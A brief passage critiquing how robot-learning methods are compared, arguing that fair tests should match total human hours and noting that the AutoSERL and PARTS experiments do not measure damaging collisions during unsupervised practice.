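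A fair test would give each approach the same number of human hours, including time spent on demonstrations, labels, resets, contracts and building simulations. The published comparisons instead match robot time or training time. The AutoSERL and PARTS experiments also measure success and speed but not damaging collisions, so they do not show whether a robot that practises without an operator causes more damage.
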